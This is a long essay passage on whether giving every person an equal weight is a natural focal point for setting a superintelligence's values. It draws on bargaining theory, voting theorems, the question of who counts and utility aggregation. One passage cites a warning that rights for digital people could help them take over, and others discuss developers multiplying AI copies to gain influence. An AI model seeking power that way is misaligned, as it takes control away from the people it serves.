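Predictions like the sceptic's can also be partly self-fulfilling. If every delegation believes the others would find equal weighting naive, none will propose it, even if all the delegates privately think it is the obvious rule. By the same logic, Habryka and others can make the rule slightly more focal by continuing to call it obvious, provided the eventual negotiators hear them.

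### Would an unequal deal hold?

Habryka's reply, that a highly unequal deal would collapse into racing, applies to selfish parties as much as generous ones. If A and B agree on their 60-40 split and leave out a third developer, C, and C's reaction makes disaster 90% likely, then A's 60% share is worth only 6% to it on average. A would be better off with 10% of a future that was sure to go well.

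But A only has to include C, not everybody, to get that safer future. A, B and C could settle on shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, which is again an argument for giving each party enough not to defect. A subsistence farmer who can't start a race would still get nothing.

Habryka's reply is much stronger if the people who might wreck a deal are numerous and hard to identify in advance. They might include employees who leak a model, small states that steal one, or citizens who bring down a government that signed away their future. If almost anyone could be a threat, the powerful might find it easiest to include everyone. Even then, they could give the more dangerous people larger shares, so Habryka would still need the simplicity of 1/n to argue for equal shares.

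Others in the thread questioned whether Habryka could know this. One asked if anybody had given even a semi-rigorous 50-50 argument that racing would ruin the future. That is a fair challenge, since Habryka presented the claim mostly as his own sense of what was plausible. The sceptic's forecast was also a judgement call, but the historical record supported it.

Habryka and a commenter also debated who makes big decisions in practice. Habryka had remarked that a nuclear launch is too urgent for a referendum. The commenter replied that countries don't hold referendums on their first-strike or second-strike policies either, even though governments can write those years in advance, which is a good answer to the point about timing. The commenter added that referendums are rare on any subject, and that getting one takes an unusual amount of coordinated rebellion against whoever is in charge. In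 the commenter's view, a handful of elites win votes or money and then do as they like, and a leader can tell anyone who objects that they should have voted for somebody else.

In a further reply in the thread, a commenter gave an economic explanation for why ordinary people have any political power. On this view, liberal governments succeed because human labour and ideas are too valuable to waste, so governments that let people flourish gain an advantage that compounds over time. Nothing guarantees that this will continue, and the commenter gave China as an example. Around 2000, American politicians expected trade and prosperity to lead the Chinese public to demand democracy, but China became much richer without giving its public political power.

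If the commenter is right, the step from democracy to equal weighting is larger than Habryka suggests. A superintelligence could do most of the work that now makes citizens valuable to their governments, so the economic pressure that helped to spread the vote might disappear just as value targets were being decided. People might still be in the habit of treating each other as political equals, but the negotiators would have less to lose by breaking it.

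### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the argument about whether equal weighting is "obvious" combines six narrower disagreements.

| Point in dispute | Case for equal weighting | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Which units symmetry covers | Individual people, any two of whom could swap places | The parties to the bargain, such as states and companies |
| Who is in the group | Everyone alive, because the boundary is simple | Animals, the dead and the unborn have claims that are as natural, and the powerful may count only those who can block a deal |
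| What to equalise | Each person's influence on the result | Each party's gain over what it would get without a deal |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Anyone who asks for more than an equal share | Anyone who wants to change the present distribution may owe a reason too |
| What the precedents show | People already accept one person, one vote, so extending it is a small step | Voters choose leaders, who then bargain with one another on quite different terms |
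| Whether equality stands out among unequal parties | It does, because any other division invites endless argument and racing | It does not, because strong parties compare every offer with what they could take by force |

The critic on Arbital illustrated the burden of proof with a new dictator who is trying not to be a jerk. People would have justified objections whether the dictator redistributed everything equally or did nothing.

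The choice of units affects several of the other disputes. If the negotiators treat states as the units, symmetry favours an equal share for each state, and one person, one vote becomes a precedent for how a state might decide what to do with its share. Even if the defenders are right that equality is simple and familiar, and that special treatment needs a reason, the outcome could still be equal shares for China and Tuvalu.

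## What symmetry proves, and between which parties

Symmetry is the only one of the four reasons for equal weighting that comes with a proof. Suppose a group has n members whose weights add up to 1, and the list of weights stays the same whenever two members swap places. If Alice and Bob swap, Bob's weight is now where Alice's was. Since the list hasn't changed, their weights must be equal. The same is true of every other pair, so all n weights are equal and each is 1/n.

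The assumption about swapping already contains most of the conclusion. For a group of two, saying that a swap leaves the weights unchanged is another way of saying that they are equal. Someone who wants a double share can accept the arithmetic and reject the assumption. The proof does establish uniqueness, which matters more for a focal point. There are infinitely many unequal lists of weights, but only one list that every swap leaves unchanged.

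But the proof never mentions people. The members could be countries, companies or dollars, and each of them would still get 1/n.

### Majority rule and the double vote

The best-known symmetry result about voting is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. A group chooses between options x and y, and each voter can back x, back y or abstain. May proved that simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

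- Decisiveness: every set of votes leads to exactly one result, which is x, y or a tie.
- Equality: rearranging the votes among the voters never changes the result.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and one voter moves towards x, then x wins.

The proof starts from equality, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose the votes split evenly and x wins. If everyone switched sides, neutrality would make y win, but the vote counts would be unchanged, so by equality x would still have to win. An even split must therefore be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for x breaks the tie in its favour, and further votes keep it ahead.

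May called the equality condition anonymity, although he remarked that "a more usual label is equality", as *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) points out. He assumed this condition, so his theorem can't be used to argue for it. *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009) illustrates this with a version of majority rule in which the first voter's ballot counts twice. That rule is decisive, neutral and positively responsive, so it fails only the equality condition, which directly forbids the double vote.

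The theorem also covers only choices between two options. With more than two, plurality voting and adding up rankings both meet the natural extensions of May's conditions, but they can pick different winners. A superintelligence would have far more than two futures to choose from, so people who agreed to count everyone equally could still disagree about how to combine their preferences.

### Symmetry with an "if"

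The mathematician John Nash used a different kind of symmetry in his 1950 theory of bargaining. Roth and Malouf (1982) set it out for two bargainers in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. Let S be the set of all pairs of payoffs (x₁, x₂) that the bargainers could reach by agreeing, and let d = (d₁, d₂) be the disagreement point, the payoffs they get if they don't agree. A *solution* is a rule that picks one pair from S for each problem (S, d). Nash's symmetry axiom requires the solution to give both bargainers the same payoff if d₁ = d₂ and S contains (x₂, x₁) whenever it contains (x₁, x₂).

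Nash added three more axioms. The bargainers shouldn't pass up an outcome that is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result, and neither should rescaling either bargainer's payoffs. He proved that exactly one solution satisfies all four axioms. Among the outcomes at least as good for both as disagreement, it picks the one that maximises (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), the product of their gains over disagreement.

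May's equality condition applies to all voters, whoever they are, but Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal payoffs only when the bargainers' positions are symmetric. The 60-40 split between developers A and B is consistent with the axiom because A could expect 50% of the influence from a race and B could expect 30%. If A gets a share x of the influence, the product of their gains over those amounts is (x − 0.5)(0.7 − x), which is largest at x = 0.6.

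Other solutions treat the two bargainers just as equally but give different answers. *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) works out four of them for a problem in which player 1 could get at most 10 lottery tickets, player 2 could get at most 5, and both would get nothing if they failed to agree.

| Solution | What it does | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
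| Equal increments | Gives both players the same gain | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Makes gains proportional to the most each player could get | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Nash | Maximises the product of the gains | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Utilitarian | Maximises the total | 9.9 | 2.1 |

None of these solutions depends on which player is which, so swapping the players' positions would swap their payoffs. Yet player 1 gets more than twice as much under the last as under the first. Symmetry narrows the choice to one division only when the bargainers are in the same position, and otherwise allows very different divisions.

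Someone who wants to weight people by wealth can accept symmetry in Nash's sense, since two equally rich people would get equal weights. To rule out weighting by wealth, a defender of equal weighting needs May's stronger version, in which wealth, skill and power make no difference to a person's weight. That is a substantial claim about what should count, and powerful negotiators are the most likely to dispute it.

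### India and Tuvalu

Even if every negotiator accepted the stronger version, they would still have to decide whether to swap people or countries. India has about 1.47 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, so Indians together get about 18% of the influence if the units are people, but India gets only 1/193, or about 0.5%, if the units are the 193 member states of the United Nations. The same proof gives both answers, though the first is about 34 times the second.

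The difference is much larger for Tuvalu, which has roughly 10,000 people. If each state divided its share equally among its citizens, a Tuvaluan would have more than 4,000 times the influence they would have under equal per-person weighting, and an Indian would have about a thirty-fourth of it. A diplomat could defend this as equality among nations, and the proof gives no grounds to object.

Grouping people doesn't always make them unequal. Bartholdi and colleagues describe nine voters in three counties of three. Each county chooses a representative by majority vote, and the three representatives then decide by majority vote. Suppose voters 1 to 5 back policy A and voters 6 to 9 back policy B. A wins because it has a majority in the first two counties. If voters 5 and 9 trade ballots, B wins because it now has a majority in the second and third counties. The system fails May's equality condition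 because the outcome changes even though the vote totals don't.

Still, no voter in this system has a special role. Bartholdi and colleagues call a voting rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place without changing the result, however people vote. Voters 1 and 4 can trade places if their whole counties do. This weaker symmetry is enough to make all weights equal in a simple weighted sum, because the rearrangement moves one person's weight to the other's place.

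It works here because the counties are the same size. Bartholdi and colleagues also give an example with 1,000 voters in which two counties have one voter each and the third has the other 998, so two people can outvote everyone else. Giving each country one share looks much more like this example than like the one with three equal counties.

In 1946 the psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed giving each country's representative a vote proportional to the square root of the country's population, a compromise that others have since suggested for a United Nations assembly. If people vote more or less at random, one voter's chance of swinging a national result shrinks with the square root of the population, so a larger country's extra weight compensates. India would have about 380 times Tuvalu's vote, although it has about 147,000 times as many people. Penrose wanted to give individuals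 equal power, so even negotiators who agree to treat people as the units could propose something other than weighting by population.

### Dividing ten dimes

People might still converge on equal division because they are used to it. Game theorists have used simulations of a simple game to try to explain how such a habit could arise. Two players each demand part of a sum of money. If the demands fit within the sum, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Any two demands that add up to exactly the sum form a Nash equilibrium, so the players, like Anna and Ben in New York, have many equilibria to choose from.

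In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), Alexander and Skyrms simulated a large population whose members meet in random pairs to divide ten dimes. Each member has a fixed demand, and demands that earn more than average become more common in the next generation. Out of 100,000 runs from random starting points, 62,209 ended with everyone demanding five. Another 27,469 ended with some members demanding four and others six, and the rest ended in more lopsided mixtures.

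The mixtures waste money. In the four-six mixture, two thirds of the population demand four dimes and always get them. The other third demand six but get nothing when they meet each other, so they also average four. Everyone would get five under equal division. Each pair could split the dimes six to four without waste if both players knew which of them was supposed to get six, but nothing distinguishes them. Equal division is the only split that uses all ten dimes and gives both players the same instruction.

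The economist Peyton Young showed in 1993 that equal division does even better if people occasionally try a demand at random. These experiments will eventually push the population out of any unequal mixture. Equal division is harder to dislodge, and as experiments become rarer, the share of time the population spends at equal division approaches 100%. But escaping an unequal mixture can take a very long time. Alexander and Skyrms calculated that in a population of 10,000, about 1,334 people who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same moment to break up the four-six mixture.

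Equal division spread much faster in a simulation that placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each player bargained with eight neighbours and copied the most successful one. It took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When the simulation drew new neighbours for each player from the whole population every generation, equal division took over in about 68% of runs.

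*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) calls the success of the equal demand a central finding about this game, one that theorists have used to help explain justice. That explanation depends on how habits spread. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) objects that the results are very different if bargaining dispositions have a genetic basis. This objection matters less here, since diplomats and executives presumably learn most of their bargaining habits from other people. A bigger problem is that the players in all these simulations look alike.

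### When the players can tell each other apart

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2000), Axtell, Epstein and Young gave the players visible tags. Their simulated agents can demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Each agent remembers what its recent opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would have won it the most against them, but sometimes demands a random amount. Of the 100 agents, 50 are tagged dark and 50 light. The tag doesn't affect an agent's abilities or what it can win, but agents keep separate memories of dark and light opponents.

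In one run, agents were close to splitting the pie equally after 150 periods, both within and between groups. In a run from a different random start, agents split the pie equally with their own kind after 225 periods, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent usually demanded 70% and the light agent settled for 30%. In a third run, the dark agents got on well with each other and dominated the light agents, who kept fighting among themselves.

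Like the ownership customs in Myerson's game, the 70-30 convention lasts because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. The tags also remove the waste that unequal division caused among the identical players with their dimes. Under the rule "Dark gets 70", nobody has to guess who should get the larger share.

Tags make unequal conventions possible but not inevitable. Equal division between and within groups is still the only convention that dominates in the very long run, and the payoffs suggest this is because it is harder to dislodge. Suppose agents remember their last 20 opponents of each type. A dark agent who is used to getting 70% will switch to demanding half once 6 of the last 20 light agents have held out for half. Under the equal convention, an agent will settle for 30% only after 9 of its last 20 opponents have demanded 70%.

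But a light agent that holds out loses its 30%, so in the simulation light agents hold out only by accident. Axtell and colleagues didn't try to measure how long the 70-30 convention takes to collapse, because collapses were too rare to study even with ten agents of each type. Real people could hold out deliberately if they organised. The commenter who wanted outsiders to unite behind equal weighting had this in mind.

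Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, rebuilt the model with agents who learn from their own past profits instead of from their opponents' demands. He concluded that such agents reinforce existing biases and keep them for a long time, and he doubted that the model explains how classes first emerge. His version is hardly more comforting for a negotiation over value targets, because states and AI developers already have long histories of unequal deals and will start with biases.

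We can't use these models to estimate how likely an unequal bargain over a superintelligence would be, because they involve thousands of small encounters between agents who learn as they go, while rivals may negotiate a value target only once. The point about labels still applies, though. Everyone in the negotiation would know which government has the most computing capacity and which developer is ahead, so "the leader gets 60%" would be as easy to follow as "dark gets 70". Unlike the tags, these differences would also affect what each party could get without a deal. In Rasmusen's (2020) bargaining model, n identical players each get 1/n, but a player who is more afraid of a breakdown in the talks gets less.

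Yudkowsky's exercise of deleting names from advice is, in effect, an attempt to remove the labels that distinguish the parties. It could help a thoughtful programmer decide what to recommend, but a negotiator can't forget who the other party is.

### What every party contains

Defenders of equal weighting have a good reason to count people rather than groups. States, companies and religions differ greatly, but all of them contain people, and counting people includes everyone exactly once. One share per state would leave out companies, because they don't contain states. If states and companies both got shares, an engineer at an AI developer would count twice, as a citizen and as an employee, while a farmer would count only once.

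People are also harder to multiply than parties. If India broke up into its 28 states and they all joined the United Nations, one share per member would give them 28 shares out of 220. Their combined influence would rise from 0.5% to nearly 13% with no change in population. A company could do the same much faster by registering subsidiaries. Negotiators who gave shares to parties would therefore also need a rule for what counts as a party, and each would have a reason to fight over it. Counting people raises its own question about which beings belong to the group, but a person can't gain shares by legally dividing into several people.

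This reply is weak because every party also has money. "One dollar, one share" is symmetric between dollars, and it is another form of Carol's rule, which weights people by their present influence. People, unlike dollars, have wishes. A value target built from wishes needs units that have them, and a state or a company has wishes only through the people who belong to it or run it.

This makes people the natural units for anyone who asks whose wishes a superintelligence should serve. But a negotiator could accept all of this and still propose that the people of each state share 1/193, or that developer A's people share 60%. As with Schelling's "dues" and "taxes", the wording of the agenda matters. People are likely to stand out as the units if the question is whose wishes count, and much less likely to if the question is what each delegation will get.

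## Where the line around "everyone" is drawn

To give everyone a 1/n share, the parties need to know n. Counting living humans gives about 8.3 billion. Adding everyone who has ever lived brings the total to more than 100 billion, and adding insects brings it to roughly ten quintillion, more than a billion insects per living person. Two negotiators could both insist on equal shares and still disagree about a farmer's share by a factor of a billion. "Everyone equally" can therefore work as a focal point only if it is also obvious to the parties who "everyone" is.

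Arbital calls the people who are still alive "a simple and obvious extrapolation base". The page defends that choice group by group, with different reasons for different groups.

### Mammals, aliens and the dead

Arbital has three replies to people who want to include all mammals:

1. People could be wrong to think that mammals should have a say. If humans who knew more would want to give them one, the system can act on that wish later, whereas a mistake in the starting list could be permanent.
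2. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. In Arbital's example, they outvote humanity and choose a world in which they are god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals.
3. Many people may not care about animals. Those who do can spend some of their own influence on protecting them, which seems fairer to everyone else than settling the matter in advance.

Arbital admits that the worries about mistakes and terrible wishes would also justify leaving out most of humanity. A project's contributors could be wrong to give other people a say, and those people might want terrible things too. Arbital would guard against terrible human wishes by letting the contributors veto the result. But they could just as easily veto a result that included animals, so the veto doesn't explain why animals are excluded. Arbital ultimately explains the exclusion by animals' lack of power. Mammals don't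 sponsor the project, can't block it, and won't get angry at people who try to take over the world.

Leaving out intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe also raises the question of power. There are other reasons to leave them out, since many might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's and humans can always choose to help them later, but they are also easier to leave out because they aren't here to protest.

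The dead are harder to exclude, because their wishes would be much more familiar and some of them contributed to the field. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, wrote about machines smarter than people in the 1960s. Arbital leaves the dead out because that is simpler and because the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". The system can still include Szilard if most living people would want that after thinking it over.

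Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take the dead more seriously in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They tentatively suggest that past generations might deserve to benefit equally from a good future, and find it very plausible that the dead should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. Equal shares would give the dead over 90%. A fair figure may well lie in between, but no negotiator could expect a rival to think of the same one. The two options that stand out are counting all the dead and counting none, and living negotiators have an obvious reason to prefer none, which helps Arbital's case.

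Arbital gives four reasons for including infants and uncontacted tribes: it is kind, it avoids offending their relatives, they will live in the future that the system shapes, and it keeps the boundary simple. Only the reason about relatives concerns power, and it hardly applies to uncontacted tribes.

| Group | Can protest now | Will live with the result | Easy to count | Likely to have familiar wishes | Arbital's verdict |
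|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living adults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In |
| Infants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In |
| Living mammals | No | Yes | No | No | Out |
| Intelligent aliens | No | Perhaps | No | No | Out |
| The dead | No | No | No | Yes | Out |
| Future people | No | Yes | No | Mostly | Out, since they don't exist yet |

No single reason, except perhaps ease of counting, puts the line at Arbital's boundary. Including only those who can protest would exclude infants, including everyone who has to live with the result would let in mice, and including everyone whose wishes are familiar would let in Szilard. Defending Arbital's boundary therefore requires combining reasons, and someone who wanted a different boundary could combine them differently.

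This is a serious problem for the boundary as a moral principle, but a smaller one for it as a focal point, because a focal point doesn't need a single good justification. Everyone had the category "living human" long before anyone argued about superintelligence, so no party can suspect another of inventing it to gain an advantage. Including every living human also avoids some fights. If infants were excluded, the parties would have to choose an age at which people start to count. A minimum age of 15 would shift influence from Niger, where nearly half the population is under 15, to Japan, where about 11% is.

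The category has some unclear cases. Arbital would include cryonics patients, who were frozen after being declared dead in the hope of later revival, provided that reviving them is possible. People could argue at length about whether to include them, but there are very few such patients.

### If power decides who gets in

Excluding animals because they lack power would, if applied consistently, also mean giving people very unequal weights, since power is a matter of degree. If a cow doesn't count because it can't withdraw support, a newborn shouldn't count either, and a president, who can withdraw a great deal of support, should count for more than a farmer.

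In the thread under *Moral Alignment*, Habryka argued that the group should consist of those who have to coordinate, and he allowed in a footnote that it might include powerful AI systems that people are cooperating with. If power consistently determines who belongs, the group could therefore include an AI system but exclude a baby.

Defenders could reply that individuals are less unequal than they look. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) quote the philosopher John Rawls's account of the conditions in which people need principles of justice. One condition is that people have roughly similar abilities, so that nobody can dominate the rest and the others can block anyone's plans by uniting. Even a president's power depends on other people obeying. If weights followed what each individual could do alone, they might be fairly equal. But a leader with an obedient superintelligence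 would need far less help from other people, so the reply is weakest in the situation the negotiators are worried about.

A better reply is that power can explain why the parties need a rule without deciding what the rule gives them. Drivers have to agree on a side of the road because they could crash into one another. A lorry can do far more damage than a bicycle, but "keep right" doesn't give the lorry driver a bigger say. Similarly, humans have to agree because they could fight over a superintelligence. Cows couldn't, so the agreement doesn't have to include them. Humans need a rule that everybody can find, and "one share per living human" is easier to find than a formula that measures each person's capacity to cause trouble. Infants are included because any line that excluded them would be harder to agree on.

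The analogy is limited because lorry drivers don't mind which side of the road they use, whereas a president would lose nearly everything by accepting a 1/n share. The reply makes the boundary consistent, but it relies almost entirely on simplicity and gives powerful parties no new reason to accept equal shares.

### Counting animals directly

A sentientist version of CEV would extrapolate the volition of every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. The argument for it starts with two narrower proposals, one that includes only the chief executive of the winning AI company and one that includes only men. The chief executive might come to care about everybody after enough reflection, but few other people would accept that as a safeguard, since their interests would count only as far as the chief executive cared about them. Under ordinary CEV, animals' interests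 would likewise count only as far as humans cared about them, and factory farming gives little reason to trust humans with those interests.

The suffering could also become much worse if a civilisation spread wild animals to other planets or simulated vast numbers of them. Under the sentientist version, the victims' own wishes would count against this. This also answers Arbital's worry about god-emperors, because some predators may want cruel things, but their far more numerous victims would want above all not to suffer.

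Arbital's alternative is for people who care about animals to use their own influence on animals' behalf. If 5% of people each gave up a tenth of their influence to prevent animal suffering, 0.5% of the total influence would go toward that goal. That could be plenty if everyone else was indifferent. But people who love wilderness and want to fill other planets with it, including predators, could easily outweigh the 0.5% without meaning any harm.

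The sentientist can also point out that men could say the same thing to women: "Those of us who care about you will spend some of our influence on you." Women would reject that offer and could do a great deal to stop the project, while chickens could do nothing. So the appeal to other people's generosity works against animals mainly because they can't refuse it. That is a poor ethical reason to exclude them, though it probably does predict where human negotiators would stop. Even the case for the sentientist version includes the concession that pushing it on decision-makers who prefer a human-only one could provoke a backlash and leave animals worse off.

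Including animals would also make equality much harder to accept. There are probably more than 100 billion wild mammals, mostly rodents and bats, so humans would have less than a tenth of the influence even if no other animals counted. One commenter on *Moral Alignment* observed that few humans want a mollusc's values to weigh as much as their own, and wondered about weighting beings by how sentient they are. But then the parties would have to agree on how many mice equal a person, and the scheme would lose the simplicity that makes equal weighting attractive.

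There are natural places to draw a wider line besides sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They think an AI system could have both without feeling anything. Their boundary could include an unfeeling machine and exclude a shrimp, while a boundary based on sentience might do the reverse. People who find "human" too narrow would still have to agree on which wider group to use.

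### People who don't exist yet

Future people have a strong claim to be counted, since they will live with the result for longer than anyone alive today and there could be far more of them. One problem with counting them all in advance is that the superintelligence's choices would affect who they are. A system that had to satisfy everyone who would ever exist could do so by creating people who are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe how designers could give a digital mind preferences that take almost nothing to fulfill, such as that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody presses a red button at least once. A system could create trillions of these minds and press the button, and nearly everyone would then count as satisfied.

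The sentientist proposal avoids this by counting only the beings that currently exist and adding new ones as they arrive. Those who already count can then decide what kinds of minds to create next, knowing that the newcomers will have a say. This stops the system from cheating on its own initiative, but a group that wanted more influence could still try to create its own supporters.

The parties could prevent that by closing the list on a particular day. Roughly 360,000 babies are born every day, so if the list closed on a Monday, the babies born on Tuesday would have no weight of their own. They would be as helpless as Monday's babies and would live in the same future, so Arbital's reasons for kindness apply to both. Leaving them out is easier to defend as a way to get an agreement than as the decent thing to do, though they would probably do fine with loving parents on the list.

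### Minds that anyone can copy

Digital minds could make this a much bigger problem. They might include AI systems with wishes or experiences of their own, and *emulations*, programs that reproduce a particular person's brain. *Ideas wanted*, a request for suggestions on LessWrong, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if a person could be copied repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply until they were an enormous majority, and that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over property rights.

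This could happen quickly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, notes that by the time anyone can run one digital mind, there will probably be enough hardware to run many. Copies would be cheap to make, people would want them because they are useful, and preventing their creation would probably take more coordination than the world could manage in time.

Suppose each copy counts as one person, and a developer can run a copy for a dollar for as long as the count takes. Matching the number of living humans would cost $8.3 billion. If developer A spends $300 billion and developer B spends $200 billion, A's copies get 59% of the influence, B's get 39%, and all living humans share less than 2%. Following the equal-weight rule would then give the two developers almost the same 60-40 split they might have negotiated by leaving everyone else out.

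The dollar price is invented, but the problem remains at any price rich parties can afford. One share per mind becomes close to one share per dollar, so Carol, who wanted weights to follow people's current influence, would get much of what she asked for. Counting minds this way also removes one of the best reasons for counting people instead of states or companies, that a person can't gain shares by dividing.

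Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy, so copying would gain them no extra voting power. They propose testing rules like this by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit how many they had. A rule we would apply to ourselves in that situation needn't be prejudiced against machines.

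Exact copies of a person who already has a share can reasonably split that share. It's less clear what to do with a copy that has lived its own life for thirty years and now disagrees with the original about nearly everything. That copy may be more like a child, and children don't take their vote out of their parents' share. An AI system that isn't a copy of anyone has no original share to divide. The parties could give one share to each distinct AI model, but then a developer could train a million slightly different models, and somebody would have to decide how different two models must be to count separately.

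The alternative is to control who makes digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman write that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies mattered morally as much as anyone else, to reduce the incentive to make them. Enforcing such limits would require inspecting privately owned computers, which is far more intrusive than taking a census.

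More recent work hasn't produced a simple replacement. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that "one person, one vote" assumes people are easy to count, and that a system able to split into duplicates and merge them again may have no definite number of persons in it. They don't think today's AI systems are persons, but they expect that developers may soon be able to build ones that are. They call for new principles, rejecting both excluding such systems for lacking feelings and giving them the same rights as humans. They also ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions, but don't claim to know the answer.

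Separate constitutions could preserve equal weights among humans, but the two groups would still have to divide influence or resources between them. Bostrom and Shulman give two reasonable but very different figures, neither of which stands out the way 1/n does. They describe a compromise that gives humans 0.01% of all resources, which could still make every human fantastically rich, and elsewhere in the same document suggest that a plausible case could be made for at least 10%.

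Counting only humans alive on an agreed date would be much simpler, and is probably the best option for anyone who wants a focal point. Nobody could gain weight by making copies. But this rule could be a serious injustice. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers Emma, an imagined emulation with a mind much like a human's, and argues that even appointing an officer to defend her interests inside the company that made her would fall far short of proper political representation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), however, warns that some rights for digital people could make it easier for them to take over by increasing their legitimate power.

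The human-only list is also easier to agree on before digital minds exist. Once they run factories or write most of the world's software, they could withdraw support, which cows and infants can't do, and Arbital's reason for leaving out animals would then be a reason to include digital minds. Negotiators who want equal shares for humans should therefore try to settle the list early, while a developer that expects to own most of the digital minds would do better to wait.

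## Equal weight of what: votes, preferences or resources

Even if the parties agree on who counts and that each of those n people gets an equal share, they still have to decide what it is a share of. Each person could get one of n votes, an equal part in a sum of everyone's preferences, or 1/n of the world's resources to use as they like. Defenders of equal weighting call it the only rule of its kind, but that is true only if these versions give the same result or one of them is much more obvious than the rest.

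### Three people and four futures

A small example shows how much the versions can differ. Three people, A, B and C, have to choose one of four futures, and they get W if they can't agree. Each person values their best future at 1 and their worst at 0.

| Future | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B want X and think Y is a little more than half as good. C would be equally happy with Y or Z, and gets nothing from X. Here are five ways to treat the three of them equally:

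| Rule | What everyone has in equal measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One vote | X wins by 2 votes to 1 |
| Add the values | The same distance between best and worst | Y wins by 2.1 to 2.0 |
| Divide each person's values by their standard deviation, then add | The same spread of values | X wins by 5.65 to 5.11 |
| Nash's product | An equal part in a product of gains over W | Y wins by 0.30 to 0.25 for Z and 0 for X |
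| Random dictator | One chance in three of deciding alone | X two times in three |

The standard deviation measures how widely someone's values are spread around their average. It is 0.354 for A and B and 0.5 for C, so dividing by it makes A's and B's values about 2.8 times as large but only doubles C's. Nash's product multiplies everyone's gains together, so X scores zero because C gains nothing from it.

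No rule in the table depends on which person is which. A and B could demand the third rule while C demanded the second, and all three could truthfully say they wanted only equality. Schelling's parachutists would have the same problem if their map showed three houses, because they could all decide to meet at a house and still go to different ones.

### Why strength of preference has no common unit

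Plurality voting uses only each person's favourite, but adding preferences together requires numbers for how strong they are. Economists usually get these numbers by asking about lotteries. Suppose we set X at 1 and W at 0 for A. If A thinks Y for certain is as good as a 55% chance of X and a 45% chance of W, then Y must be 0.55. This number is called a *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, named after the two people who worked out when such numbers exist.

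The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer scale assigns to freezing and boiling. If we set W at 20 and X at 120 instead, Y would be at 75 and A would make the same choices. These numbers let us compare A's preferences with one another but not with C's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give an example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, where Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka. Their utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's.

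Even when everyone has equal weight in a sum, changing the size of the unit on one person's scale can change which future wins. If we divide all of C's values by ten, C will still make the same choices, but X beats Y by 2.0 to 1.2. If we multiply them by ten, Y wins by 11.1 to 2.0. Changing where someone's scale starts doesn't affect which future wins, because it adds the same amount to every future.

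The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out a version with three assumptions:

- Every person's preferences, and society's, obey the standard axioms for choosing between lotteries.
- If everyone thinks lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, so does society. If at least one of them also strictly prefers p, society strictly prefers it.
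- For each person there is some pair of lotteries that matters to that person and to nobody else.

Given any von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities v₁ to vₙ for the people and v₀ for society, there is then exactly one set of positive weights w₁ to wₙ, and one constant c, for which

v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

for every lottery p. So society has to maximise a weighted sum. But the weights depend on the units. If we rewrite A's utilities so that every number is ten times as large, A's weight drops to a tenth of what it was, and society ranks everything as before. Agreeing on equal weights without agreeing on units is like agreeing that three countries will each pay 100 without naming a currency.

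Harsanyi's assumptions don't require equal weights even once the units are fixed, so equality has to come from a further assumption. According to *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017), Harsanyi's assumptions would let a planner almost ignore someone with "bad taste", or give extra weight to someone with very unusual preferences to protect minorities.

Scholars have also long disputed whether the theorem concerns well-being at all. Karni and Weymark explain that other numbers, such as the squares of positive utilities, would describe the same choices equally well, but society would no longer be maximising a weighted sum of those numbers. We therefore need a separate argument for treating the von Neumann-Morgenstern numbers as the measure of well-being.

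### Two ways to give everyone an equal say

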